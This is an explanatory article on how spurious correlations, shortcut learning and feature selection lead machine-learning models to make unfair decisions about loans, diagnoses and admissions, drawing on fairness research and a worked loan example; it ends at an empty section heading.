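# Spurious correlations and feature choice as sources of unfair model decisions

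## What is a spurious correlation, and when does relying on one make a decision unfair?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a piece of information and an outcome that holds in a model's training data but has no proper bearing on the task. Banks, hospitals, welfare agencies and employers use models built from past records to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment, a benefit or a job interview. These models are built by searching the records for anything that correlates with the outcome. Some of the correlations are real evidence about the person, but others are accidents of record-keeping or stand-ins for race or sex. A model that relies on such accidents or stand-ins can turn people down for reasons unrelated to whether they would repay the loan or do the job well.

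Suppose a lender trains a model to predict whether loan applicants will repay, using its files on past borrowers. Each file contains features, the pieces of information the model takes as input, which here are income, existing debts and years at the current address. Each file also has a label, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, which here is "repaid" or "defaulted". Training adjusts the model to match the old labels as closely as possible. The lender then runs the model on a new applicant, whose label is not yet known.

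A protected attribute is a characteristic that a decision should not depend on. For American lenders, Regulation B (published in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations) lists these attributes: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of one's rights under consumer credit law. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, suggest the languages an applicant speaks at home as an example. When a trained model relies on a spurious correlation, researchers often call the result a shortcut. The data can contain a spurious correlation without the model relying on it.

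### Three meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians use the word narrowly, for a correlation that is not causal. The moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so anyone who predicts the tide from the moonlight will do fairly well, even though shining a lamp on the sea does nothing to it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use this example and then show how seldom machine-learning researchers mean the same thing. Of the 287 papers they read, 12 treated spuriousness as a matter of causation. In 126 the complaint was that the link fails on new data, in 104 that the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that using it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. (Some papers made more than one complaint.)

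For decisions about people, it helps to distinguish three meanings of "spurious". A correlation can be *unstable*, meaning it breaks in new data; *non-causal*, meaning that changing the feature would not change the outcome; or *illegitimate*, meaning the feature should not count, however well it predicts. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) come close to the third meaning when they informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. They add that this judgement must be made separately for each problem.

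Often all three hold at once. Bell and Wang describe a model that was meant to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals but had learned to detect the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. It did so because both the token's position and the rate of disease differed between hospitals. The token does not cause pneumonia, its position would mislead the model at a hospital where technicians place it differently, and no patient would accept it as grounds for a diagnosis.

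Credit law can forbid lenders from using a feature even when its correlation with the outcome is stable and causal. *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, the part of the CFPB's Regulation B on what lenders may consider, bars lenders from using aggregate statistics about how likely any category of people is to have or raise children, or to lose income for that reason. It makes no exception for accurate statistics. The ban would apply even if the statistics had held for decades and reflected a real cause, such as the drop in income when parents take leave.

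European insurance law went through a similar change. An EU directive had let member states allow different premiums for men and women where accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. As the EU Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) records in its case note *CJEU – C 236/09*, the Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that this exception would be invalid from 21 December 2012. The change in the law did not make the actuarial tables any less accurate. In American lending, a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor but may not count it against an applicant of 62 or over.

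The strength of a correlation is a poor guide to whether it is spurious, though some definitions suggest otherwise. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define the spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, argues instead that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, depending on the task. If the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy, the water in the background of a photograph is spurious. If the task were to sort them by habitat, the background would be relevant and the anatomy spurious.

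The three meanings also require different evidence. A lender can test for instability by running the model on new records. Causation is harder to establish. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy model of language to show that a feature can correlate with the label even if changing the feature wouldn't change the label, and can be uncorrelated with the label even if changing the feature would. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the dangerous correlations requires domain knowledge. No dataset can settle whether a feature is legitimate.

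### A rule that is 90% accurate

To see how a shortcut affects people, suppose a lender has 1,000 past borrowers in two groups, and group membership is the attribute in question. The figures in this example are invented and more lopsided than most real ones.

| | Repaid (label 1) | Defaulted (label 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (attribute 1) | 450 | 50 |
| Group 0 (attribute 0) | 50 | 450 |

A rule that uses only the attribute approves everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 0. It is right about 900 of the 1,000 people, so it is 90% accurate. But it is wrong about everyone in the two mixed cells, refusing 50 reliable borrowers from group 0 and approving 50 people from group 1 who will not repay their loans.

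Checking accuracy group by group would not reveal the problem, because the rule is right about 450 of the 500 people in each group. The failure shows only when one also splits the data by label. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for the combination of label and attribute where the model does worst, is zero here. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), a paper on training models to avoid spurious correlations, treats a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong sign that a model relies on one.

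The lender could also have a second feature, a summary of the applicant's bank statements, which indicates the right answer for 80% of the people in every cell. A rule based only on this summary is 80% accurate both overall and in its worst cell. Ordinary training minimises average error, so it favours the rule based on the attribute over this one.

Letting the model use both features does not help either. Among group 0 applicants with good statements, 40 repaid (four fifths of 50) and 90 defaulted (one fifth of 450), so refusing all of them makes the fewest mistakes. Among group 1 applicants with bad statements, 90 repaid and 40 defaulted, so approving all of them makes the fewest mistakes. The most accurate rule therefore follows the attribute whenever the bank statements disagree with it, and a reliable borrower from group 0 cannot get a loan by keeping good accounts.

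Using the attribute rule also hurts the lender if the link later weakens. If next year's applicants are split evenly among the four cells, with 250 in each, the attribute rule's accuracy drops to 50%, while the statement rule's stays at 80%.

### Two ways to lose

The attribute rule does two kinds of harm, which Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) call *error disparity* and *outcome disparity* in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*. An error disparity exists when a model makes larger errors for people with one value of an attribute than for people with another. An outcome disparity exists when the predictions for a group differ from an ideal distribution, which somebody has to choose.

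Filters for abusive posts are an example of the first harm. Minority groups attract a great deal of abuse online, so there is a true and stable correlation between a post mentioning them and being abusive. A filter that uses this correlation will also flag harmless posts that mention them, and Bell and Wang cite findings that such systems often rate neutral words like "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. This harms the people who break the pattern, like the 50 reliable borrowers in group 0.

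The second harm falls on a group as a whole, and is harder to define because it depends on that ideal distribution. An image generator asked for a chief executive may return mostly men in suits. Most chief executives of large American companies are men, so the output matches the facts, and whether it counts as a disparity depends on whether the world as it is should be the standard. In the loan example, group 0 as a whole gets refusals. Some people may accept a lower approval rate if the group's members default more often for reasons the lender regards as fair grounds, but fewer will accept it if the defaults follow from earlier mistreatment.

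American credit law currently gives the second harm little weight. A neutral-looking rule has a disparate impact when it harms one protected group more than others, whatever the intention. According to the CFPB, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits such a rule only if it serves as a proxy designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disfavouring people based on a protected characteristic.

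### The measures, and why they conflict

Each common fairness measure quantifies one of these concerns. In the loan example, the favourable prediction is "will repay", and the lender approves every applicant who receives it.

- *Demographic parity* holds when each group receives the favourable prediction at the same rate.
- The *true positive rate* is the share of people with label 1 for whom the model predicts 1: here, the reliable borrowers who get a loan.
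- The *false positive rate* is the share of people with label 0 for whom the model predicts 1: here, the defaulters who get a loan.
- *Equalized odds* holds when the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

A false positive benefits a borrower who is wrongly predicted to repay a loan, but in a tool that predicts reoffending it means labelling a harmless person dangerous. It therefore helps to know which outcome counts as "positive" before interpreting a false positive rate.

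For the two rules above, the numbers come out as follows.

| | Attribute rule, group 1 / group 0 | Statement rule, group 1 / group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100% / 0% | 74% / 26% |
| True positive rate | 100% / 0% | 80% / 80% |
| False positive rate | 100% / 0% | 20% / 20% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 90% / none approved | 97% / 31% |

The statement rule satisfies equalized odds exactly but fails demographic parity by a wide margin. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) similarly notes that a low worst-group error does not imply that a model meets other fairness criteria.

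The problem comes from base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome. Here 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 repay. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would approve people in those proportions, so it would violate demographic parity more severely than the statement rule does. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for ruling out such a model. They also object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match.

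Equalized odds also has a drawback, shown in the last row of the table. Approved applicants have a 97% chance of repaying in group 1 and a 31% chance in group 0, so a loan officer who sees the approvals has a reason to treat the two groups differently. Ideally, a given score would correspond to the same chance of repayment in both groups, a property called calibration. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can be calibrated in each group, and also have the same average in both groups among people who repay and among people who default, only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even approximately meeting all three conditions requires coming close to one of those situations.

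*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) puts the conflict into a formula. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of positive predictions that turn out right, and FNR for the share of true positives that the model misses. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The paper applies it to COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the first factor is about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Any model whose positive predictions are equally reliable in both groups, and that misses the same share of reoffenders in both, must therefore have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

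Credit scores show the same tension. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American scores from 2003 to compare ways of setting the cutoff for a loan. A single cutoff made it much harder for Black borrowers who would not have defaulted to qualify than for other borrowers who would not have defaulted, while separate cutoffs that equalised approval rates across racial groups made it easier.

A gap in error rates alone is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on a shortcut. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor, built from representative data, will generally perform differently across groups when the groups differ.

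How the data came about can favour one fairness measure over another. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, study cases like pneumonia and sex, which both affect an X-ray and are correlated without either causing the other. In such cases, a model whose predictions are independent of sex given the true diagnosis (a slightly stronger form of equalized odds) keeps the same average error when the link between sex and disease changes, as long as the overall rate of disease stays the same. This is why the statement rule held at 80%. Demographic parity conflicts with that kind of robustness. But where the features cause the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to the attribute, Veitch and colleagues find that a model unaffected by the attribute will satisfy demographic parity instead. They leave open whether it is ethically sound to choose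 a fairness measure this way.

All of these measures can also fail to distinguish between lenders that score applicants on different features. Hardt and colleagues describe two hypothetical lenders. One bases its scores partly on a feature such as home language, which adds no information about repayment once the applicant's group is known. The other uses income, which predicts repayment directly but also differs between groups. Most people would call the first lender's scoring profiling but hesitate to say the same of the second's. Yet both lenders can produce the same joint statistics of group, score and repayment, in which case every measure that uses only those three quantities gives them the same result.

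## Why do models learn to rely on attributes that are irrelevant to the task?

The loan example was constructed so that group membership matched repayment for 900 of 1,000 borrowers. In real records, such a match results from how the records arose. A model comes to rely on an irrelevant attribute when the attribute predicts the label for this reason and training settles on it even though better evidence is available.

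### How an attribute comes to predict the label

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) works out the possible causes for medical images. In an unbiased dataset, signs of the patient's group add no information about the label once every sign of disease in the scan is known. A dataset can break this condition in three ways, and even a perfectly trained model will then use group information.

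The same condition may look different in different groups (a *presentation disparity*). Suppose doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors elsewhere. The same disease then looks more advanced in that region's scans, and a model gains accuracy on its training data by identifying a scan's region, for instance from quirks of the local machine.

Groups may have different base rates (a *prevalence disparity*). Alzheimer's disease is more common in old age, so a model that predicts patients' outcomes from brain scans does better if it picks up signs of age.

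People or software may also label the groups by different standards (an *annotation disparity*). In a hypothetical case from Jones and colleagues, developers turn radiologists' written reports into labels using a language model that is more accurate in English than in Spanish, so patients with Spanish reports get wrong labels more often. A classifier trained on those labels will repeat the errors wherever it detects that an image came from a scanner at a Spanish-speaking hospital.

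Skewed sampling can create a difference in base rates that does not exist in the population. Jones and colleagues describe a set of skin-lesion images from dermatology clinics, which some racial groups can reach more easily than others. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 suspicious lesions are cancerous in each of two groups. Everyone in the first group sees a dermatologist, so 10% of that group's images show cancer. In the second group, only 80 people with cancer and 120 without it get an appointment, so 40% of that group's images show cancer. A model trained on these images will treat the second group's skin as a sign of cancer. Ye and colleagues note that chance alone can produce such a link in a small dataset.

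Several of these causes can affect the same task. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of diagnosing disease from chest X-rays. The disease may be more common among the men in the dataset, one sex may be diagnosed later and so look sicker on the image, and hospitals may diagnose men and women differently. Any of these would lead a model trained in the ordinary way to use the patient's sex. The paper also builds on these causes to prove a limit on what erasing protected information can achieve.

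Such a link can be legitimate. For example, a model that ignored age would serve Alzheimer's patients worse. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the link would still exist if the model were used in an unbiased setting. Here too, the data cannot show whether the link is legitimate, since Jones and colleagues pair each unfair example with a fair one that would look the same in the records.

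A biased link also does little damage if the model cannot tell the groups apart. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) trained classifiers to recognise patients' age group, sex, race or skin type from medical images. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (guessing gives 0.5). Sex was hard to recognise from retinal photographs, with an AUC of 0.64, but easy to recognise from chest X-rays, at 0.98 or more. The AUC for race on chest X-rays was about 0.94.

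They then relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained disease classifiers on the corrupted labels, and tested them on correct ones. When the AUC for telling the groups apart was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above that, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further the easier the groups were to tell apart, while the other group was mostly unharmed. A model that can't distinguish the groups has to apply one rule to everybody, so the correct labels of one group make up for the errors in the other's.

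### Why training settles on the easier feature

Ordinary training favours an attribute that predicts the label better than the legitimate evidence does, as in the loan example. But networks can also favour an attribute that predicts no better, if it is easier to extract. Harshay Shah and colleagues tested this in 2020, in an experiment described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). Each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck. The 0 always came with a car and the 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change them. Neither larger networks nor several standard remedies helped. However, the 2026 paper examines the strongest components of what the networks learn and finds that the networks generally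 do pick up the vehicle.

How easy a feature is to learn depends partly on the raw data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that networks first learn whatever varies most across the inputs, such as colour in a set of red and green digits.

An easy feature slows the learning of harder ones because examples that the model can already classify with it have little further effect on training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce its error. With the usual measure of error for yes-or-no labels, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, so an example it gets right with 99% confidence changes them very little.

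Suppose the 1,000 borrowers' full bank statements contain a pattern that gives the right answer for all of them but takes a long time to learn. At first the model gives every answer a probability of 50%, so each borrower's example pushes the model towards the pattern with a force of 0.5, or 500 in total. Group membership is a single number, so the model quickly learns to use it and gives a probability of 90% to the answer it suggests. The push from each example is now 0.1 for the 900 borrowers who fit the shortcut and 0.9 for the 100 exceptions. On the weight for group membership, these pushes total 90 in each direction and cancel out. On the weights for the pattern, they add up to only 180. If group membership had matched repayment for 990 borrowers instead of 900, the total would be about 20.

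*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* (the gradient is the adjustment to the network's weights computed from the training examples). In one experiment, the dog pictures were brighter than the cat pictures, and the network sorted them by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) then proved a version of the effect for very wide networks, under the simplifying assumption that their output is a linear function of their weights. It showed that when two features overlap, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one.

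The same paper measured the harm on CelebA, a set of about 162,000 celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men make up 0.85% of the pictures. A network with ordinary training was 94.6% accurate on average but only 40.4% accurate on blond men, its worst group.

Its other test used coloured digits, which the network had to classify as 0–4 or 5–9. Colour matched the label for 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0% on the test, so the shapes were learnable. This result is weaker evidence for a preference for easy features, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Shape could predict only 75% of the labels, so colour was the better predictor in training as well as the easier one.

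*Gradient Starvation* also discusses a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could get a perfect score on the book's positions by learning chess or by just learning to follow the arrows. Following the arrows is a problem only because, once the network can do it, almost no error remains from which it could learn chess.

Some training methods favor easy features more strongly than others. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of adjusting the weights after each small batch of examples, with Muon, a newer method that learns features at more even rates. The shortcut was a single pixel added to images of digits. When the pixel was faint, models trained with SGD did better because they relied mostly on the digit. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because SGD then produced models that relied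 mostly on the pixel.

### A proof for a simple case

Many decisions depend on combinations of facts. For example, whether a large debt is safe can depend on the borrower's income. The simplest problem of this kind is XOR ("exclusive or"), in which the label is 1 if two yes-or-no inputs differ and 0 if they match. Neither input alone helps predict the label.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that SGD prioritizes a shortcut when one is available alongside an XOR problem. Each example has *d* yes-or-no inputs. Two of them determine the label by the XOR rule, a third, the shortcut, matches the label in nearly every example, and the rest are random noise. The model is a network with one hidden layer, and SGD trains it on fresh examples at every step.

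They show that as *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% on those where it fails. This happens even after training on roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The network's weights on both features grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut has a head start. Because the shortcut is an input that matches the label on its own, training pushes a neuron's weight on it in a consistent direction almost from the first step. The push towards XOR depends mostly on how closely the neuron's weights already match the right combination of inputs, and at the start they barely do. The rest of that push is smaller than the push towards the shortcut by a factor of about √*d*, or 100 when there are 10,000 inputs. The shortcut soon determines every prediction. As the network then grows more confident on the ordinary examples,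 the push towards XOR shrinks exponentially.

The proof assumes a wide network, small starting weights, large batches and correct labels. Its most restrictive assumption is that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In real data this share can be very small, as with blond men in CelebA, but it does not shrink to zero.

For the case where the share of exceptions is fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation instead of a full proof. In simulations with 100 inputs, the network eventually learned XOR if exceptions were common enough. It also kept the shortcut, with some neurons carrying XOR and others carrying the shortcut.

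In the calculation, which follows a single neuron, λ is the share of exceptions. Once the shortcut is in place, the XOR feature grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ).

The first factor, 2λ(1 − λ), is the leftover push from the loan example. With 10% exceptions, it is 0.18 per borrower, or 180 for 1,000 borrowers. The whole rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%, so the network takes longer to learn the real rule when exceptions are rarer.

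### Memorising the exceptions

The network in the XOR proof gets new examples at every step, whereas a lender trains its model repeatedly on a fixed set of files. A large enough model can then reduce its remaining error by memorising the exceptions instead of learning the real rule.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect by training the same simple model on two versions of a dataset. Both versions contained a real feature and a shortcut that was faster to learn but matched the label only 90% of the time. In the first version, which had no other features, the model learned the shortcut and kept getting the exceptions to it wrong, then switched to the real feature and also did well on new exceptions. In the second version, each example also had its own random details, like the exact dates and amounts in a loan file. The model used these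 to fit the exceptions one by one, so its training error fell to zero, but it failed on new exceptions.

Bayat and colleagues also prove a version of this for linear models. If each example has enough details of its own and the model can learn the shortcut fast enough, its predictions for new cases almost always follow the shortcut. This holds even when the shortcut matches the label in only slightly more than half of the training examples.

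A more realistic task shows signs of the same behaviour. Waterbirds is a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much less probability a network would give to a picture's correct label if that picture were missing from the training data. A large drop means the network had memorised the picture. The drops were larger for birds on the unusual background.

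Memorisation also hides the problem. If a lender checked such a model against its own files, it would find that the model approved all 50 reliable borrowers from group 0, even though the model would still refuse new applicants just like them.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had earlier shown in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) that larger models can be worse in this respect. They trained models of increasing size, giving extra weight to the rare groups so that errors on them would count as much as errors on the common ones. The table gives the error on new cases in the group where each model did worst.

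| Data | Best small model | Large models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | about 55% |

Larger models had lower average error in all three cases, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen them. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

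Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend towards the solution that requires the least memorising. In the loan example, the rule based on group membership is wrong about 100 borrowers, and the one based on the summary of bank statements is wrong about 200. A large enough model can memorise the borrowers its rule gets wrong and reach a perfect training score with either rule, but using group membership leaves it half as many borrowers to memorise. Small models cannot memorise these borrowers, so the extra weight on the exceptions forces them to use the summary of bank statements.

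The simulations support this account. Increasing model size no longer hurt performance when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, or when exceptions were as common as ordinary cases. Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear models. They showed that a large enough model gets at least two thirds of the examples in its worst group wrong, while a small one gets less than a quarter wrong. The theorem applies only when the shortcut holds for at least 99.95% of the training examples.

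### Does scale cure the problem?

These experiments trained fairly small models on one task at a time. Developers now often start from a large general model trained on web data, which might be varied enough to keep the model from relying on crude shortcuts. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested this on 194 public vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The models came from 16 families and 24 training datasets and had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (weights). None was trained on the test tasks, so they had no task-specific exceptions to memorise.

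Each model was tested on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. ImageNet measures general accuracy at recognising objects. CelebA has one biased attribute, because hair colour correlates with sex. UrbanCars has two. Its task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can point to the wrong answer. For CelebA and UrbanCars, the measure is worst-group accuracy. The table shows rank correlations between model size and performance, which would be 1 if larger models always did better and 0 if there were no tendency either way.

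| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change when only model size increases (percentage points) | +2.63 | −0.56 | −4.22 |
| Comparisons where the larger model did better / worse | 25 / 1 | 10 / 16 | 12 / 13 |

The last two rows compare models that differ only in size. On CelebA, larger models tend to do better across the whole collection, but not when everything else is held fixed. Their advantage may therefore come from other differences, such as better training data.

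The drop of 4.22 points on UrbanCars is weak evidence that increasing model size does harm. The 26 comparisons overlap because they include every possible pair of models from only 11 matched sets. Individual results also vary widely. In one set, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as the models grew. The comparisons do show that a larger model gives no dependable protection when two biased attributes are present.

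On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.52 when the background and the second object both fit the car, but only 0.16 when both conflict with it. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context points to the right answer. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy is nearly the same in both cases, at 0.53 when the context fits and 0.54 when it conflicts.

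Sarridis and colleagues also attribute gains of up to 25 points to careful selection of the training data. They compared the average scores of models trained on one curated dataset and models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, but the models also differ in other ways. Models trained on another curated dataset of similar size, MetaCLIP2-2.5B, averaged 49.7% on UrbanCars, below the 54.1% average for models trained on the unfiltered dataset. The study also leaves open how models much larger than 3.6 billion parameters behave.

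*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) offers a reason why more data might help where a larger model does not. It treats learning as finding the shortest full description of the training labels, which consists of a rule plus whatever the rule fails to predict. A shortcut is a short rule with many exceptions, while the real rule is longer but has fewer. Doubling the data doubles the number of exceptions to list without making either rule longer, so with enough data the real rule gives the shorter description. In tests on partly synthetic data, networks switched between features in the order this account predicts. More data can also do harm when the spurious feature is the more complicated one, because a small dataset keeps the model from learning it and a larger one makes it worth learning.

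## How does the choice of features decide who is harmed?

A model can rely on a shortcut only if its inputs contain one. Someone must choose the model's features before training, and that choice also determines which facts can count in an applicant's favour.

### How developers choose features

Developers choose some features by hand. Credit staff list the facts they believe are relevant to repayment. According to *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), a report by the law firm Relman Colfax, many lenders then remove any that people might see as stand-ins for a protected group or that might damage the lender's reputation.

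When many candidate features remain, an algorithm can narrow them down. A *filter* scores each feature before any model is trained, often by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. A *wrapper* trains models on different sets of features and keeps the set whose model makes the fewest mistakes on records held back from training. An *embedded* method selects features during training. The best-known one, the lasso, penalises large weights, which pushes the weights of weak features to zero.

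All these methods score a feature highly if it predicts the label, whatever the reason. In the loan example, 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 repaid. Suppose the lender deletes group membership from its files but keeps each borrower's neighbourhood. In group 1, 90% of people live in the east of the city, and in group 0, 90% live in the west. Neighbourhood has no other connection with repayment. If the lender guesses that everyone in the east repays and everyone in the west defaults, it is right about 820 of the 1,000 borrowers. If it uses the summary of bank statements instead, it is right about only 800.

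A filter would therefore rank the neighbourhood first, since it gives 0.32 bits of information about repayment and the bank statements give 0.28. A wrapper that counts mistakes might drop the bank statements, because the most accurate rule would still make 180 mistakes with them included. Adding group membership would not improve that rule either.

Many filters also penalise redundancy, to avoid picking the same information twice. A common version chooses features one at a time and gives each candidate *f* the score

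score(*f*) = I(*f*; label) − average of I(*f*; *s*) over the features *s* already chosen,

where I is mutual information. Suppose the files also show each borrower's mobile network, which is another proxy that matches the group for 90% of people. Once the filter has chosen the neighbourhood, the mobile network scores 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. The penalty eliminates the spare proxy but leaves the first one in place. It also cuts the score of the bank statements from 0.28 to 0.17, because they overlap with the neighbourhood, even though they do so only because both predict repayment.

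The neighbourhood is a useful proxy only because the two groups have different base rates of repayment. If both groups repaid equally often, the neighbourhood would carry no information about repayment, and any of these methods would discard it unless a chance pattern in the data made it look useful. If the other features fully accounted for the difference between the groups, a wrapper would also gain nothing from the neighbourhood, although a filter that scores features one at a time would still rank it highly.

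### A feature that works for one group only

Features can produce unequal decisions even when base rates are equal and every label is correct. Haider, Clifton and Zhou demonstrate this in *Unfair AI* with simulated college admissions data. Each dataset has 10,000 applicants, split evenly between a privileged and an unprivileged group, and the same share of each group would succeed at college. The model uses two features, a test score and a grade average.

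Among privileged applicants, those who would succeed average 13 on the test and those who would fail average 3, with a standard deviation of 2. Their grades are unrelated to success. Among unprivileged applicants, the test score is unrelated to success, but grades average 10 for those who would succeed and 0 for those who would fail. These grades have a standard deviation of 5, so they predict success less reliably than the test does for privileged applicants. A separate model for each group would be right about more than 99% of privileged applicants and 84% to 87% of unprivileged ones.

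Anti-discrimination law in many countries rules out separate models for each group, so Haider and colleagues trained one model for all applicants without giving it their group. Over the whole dataset, the test score is the less noisy signal, and with these settings the model gives a point on the test about three times the weight of a point in the grade average. An unprivileged applicant's result therefore depends heavily on the test score, which is noise for that group. The table shows the results as the share of applicants who would succeed rose.

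| Applicants who would succeed | Admitted, privileged / unprivileged | Admitted among those who would fail, privileged / unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21.1% / 15.4% | 0.3% / 7.2% |
| 50% | 49.9% / 49.4% | 3.0% / 25.9% |
| 75% | 78.3% / 85.6% | 13.6% / 61.3% |

The figures for 25% imply that the model admitted about five in six of the privileged applicants who would succeed, but only two in five of the unprivileged ones. Because the model gives little weight to unprivileged applicants' best evidence, their scores bunch in the middle. The model sets a high bar when few applicants would succeed, so most unprivileged applicants fall below it. When most applicants would succeed, the bar is low enough that most unprivileged applicants clear it, including many who will drop out. Haider and colleagues liken this second case to colleges that admit unqualified minority students and leave them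 with debt.

A shortage of places made the gap larger. With places for only 10% of applicants, the model chose privileged applicants three times as often as the other group when 25% of applicants would succeed, and more than nine times as often when 75% would. The gap nearly vanished when Haider and colleagues made the grades as informative for one group as the test was for the other, so the harm came from one group having weaker evidence, not merely different evidence.

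Haider and colleagues expect this situation to be common because developers tend to belong to the privileged group and to think of features that work for people like themselves. They compare it to medical teaching about heart attacks, which long focused on chest pain, although women are more likely than men to have symptoms such as nausea, shortness of breath and jaw pain.

Their evidence from real data is weaker. They predicted reoffending in the COMPAS data from one feature at a time and found that the number of juvenile felonies gave 61% accuracy for white defendants and 50% for Black defendants. But 39% of white and 51% of Black defendants in such data reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend is correct for 61% of white and 49% of Black defendants. The different reoffending rates could explain almost all of the difference in accuracy, so it is little evidence that a juvenile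 record predicts reoffending better for one group.

### A feature that is missing

Feature selection can make the admissions problem worse by removing the only feature that predicts success for a group. Suppose half the simulated applicants would succeed and the college wants to keep a single feature. The test score alone predicts the outcome correctly for about 75% of all applicants and the grade average for about 67%, so a selector keeps the test score, which leaves decisions about unprivileged applicants no better than chance.

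In the loan example, a lender that kept neighbourhood as a feature and dropped the bank statements would refuse 45 of the 50 reliable borrowers in group 0. These borrowers have good accounts, but none of the model's inputs could show it.

Adding features can therefore help the people whom a model treats worst. Upstart, the lending platform in Relman Colfax's report, used unusual data such as education when it launched in 2014. One reason it gave was that it hoped to approve more people with short credit histories, about whom the usual features provide little information. Haider and colleagues recommend involving the people a model affects in its design, to find features that predict well for everyone.

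Evidence of merit can also be missing because the training data lacks whole records. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), an earlier report in the same series, points out that Upstart's training data covered only loans that the company had approved and applicants had accepted. If an earlier model wrongly rated a reliable applicant as a high risk, that person got no loan and left no repayment record to expose the mistake. Later models trained on the same data cannot learn from that mistake, whichever features they use.

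### A school's average in place of the borrower

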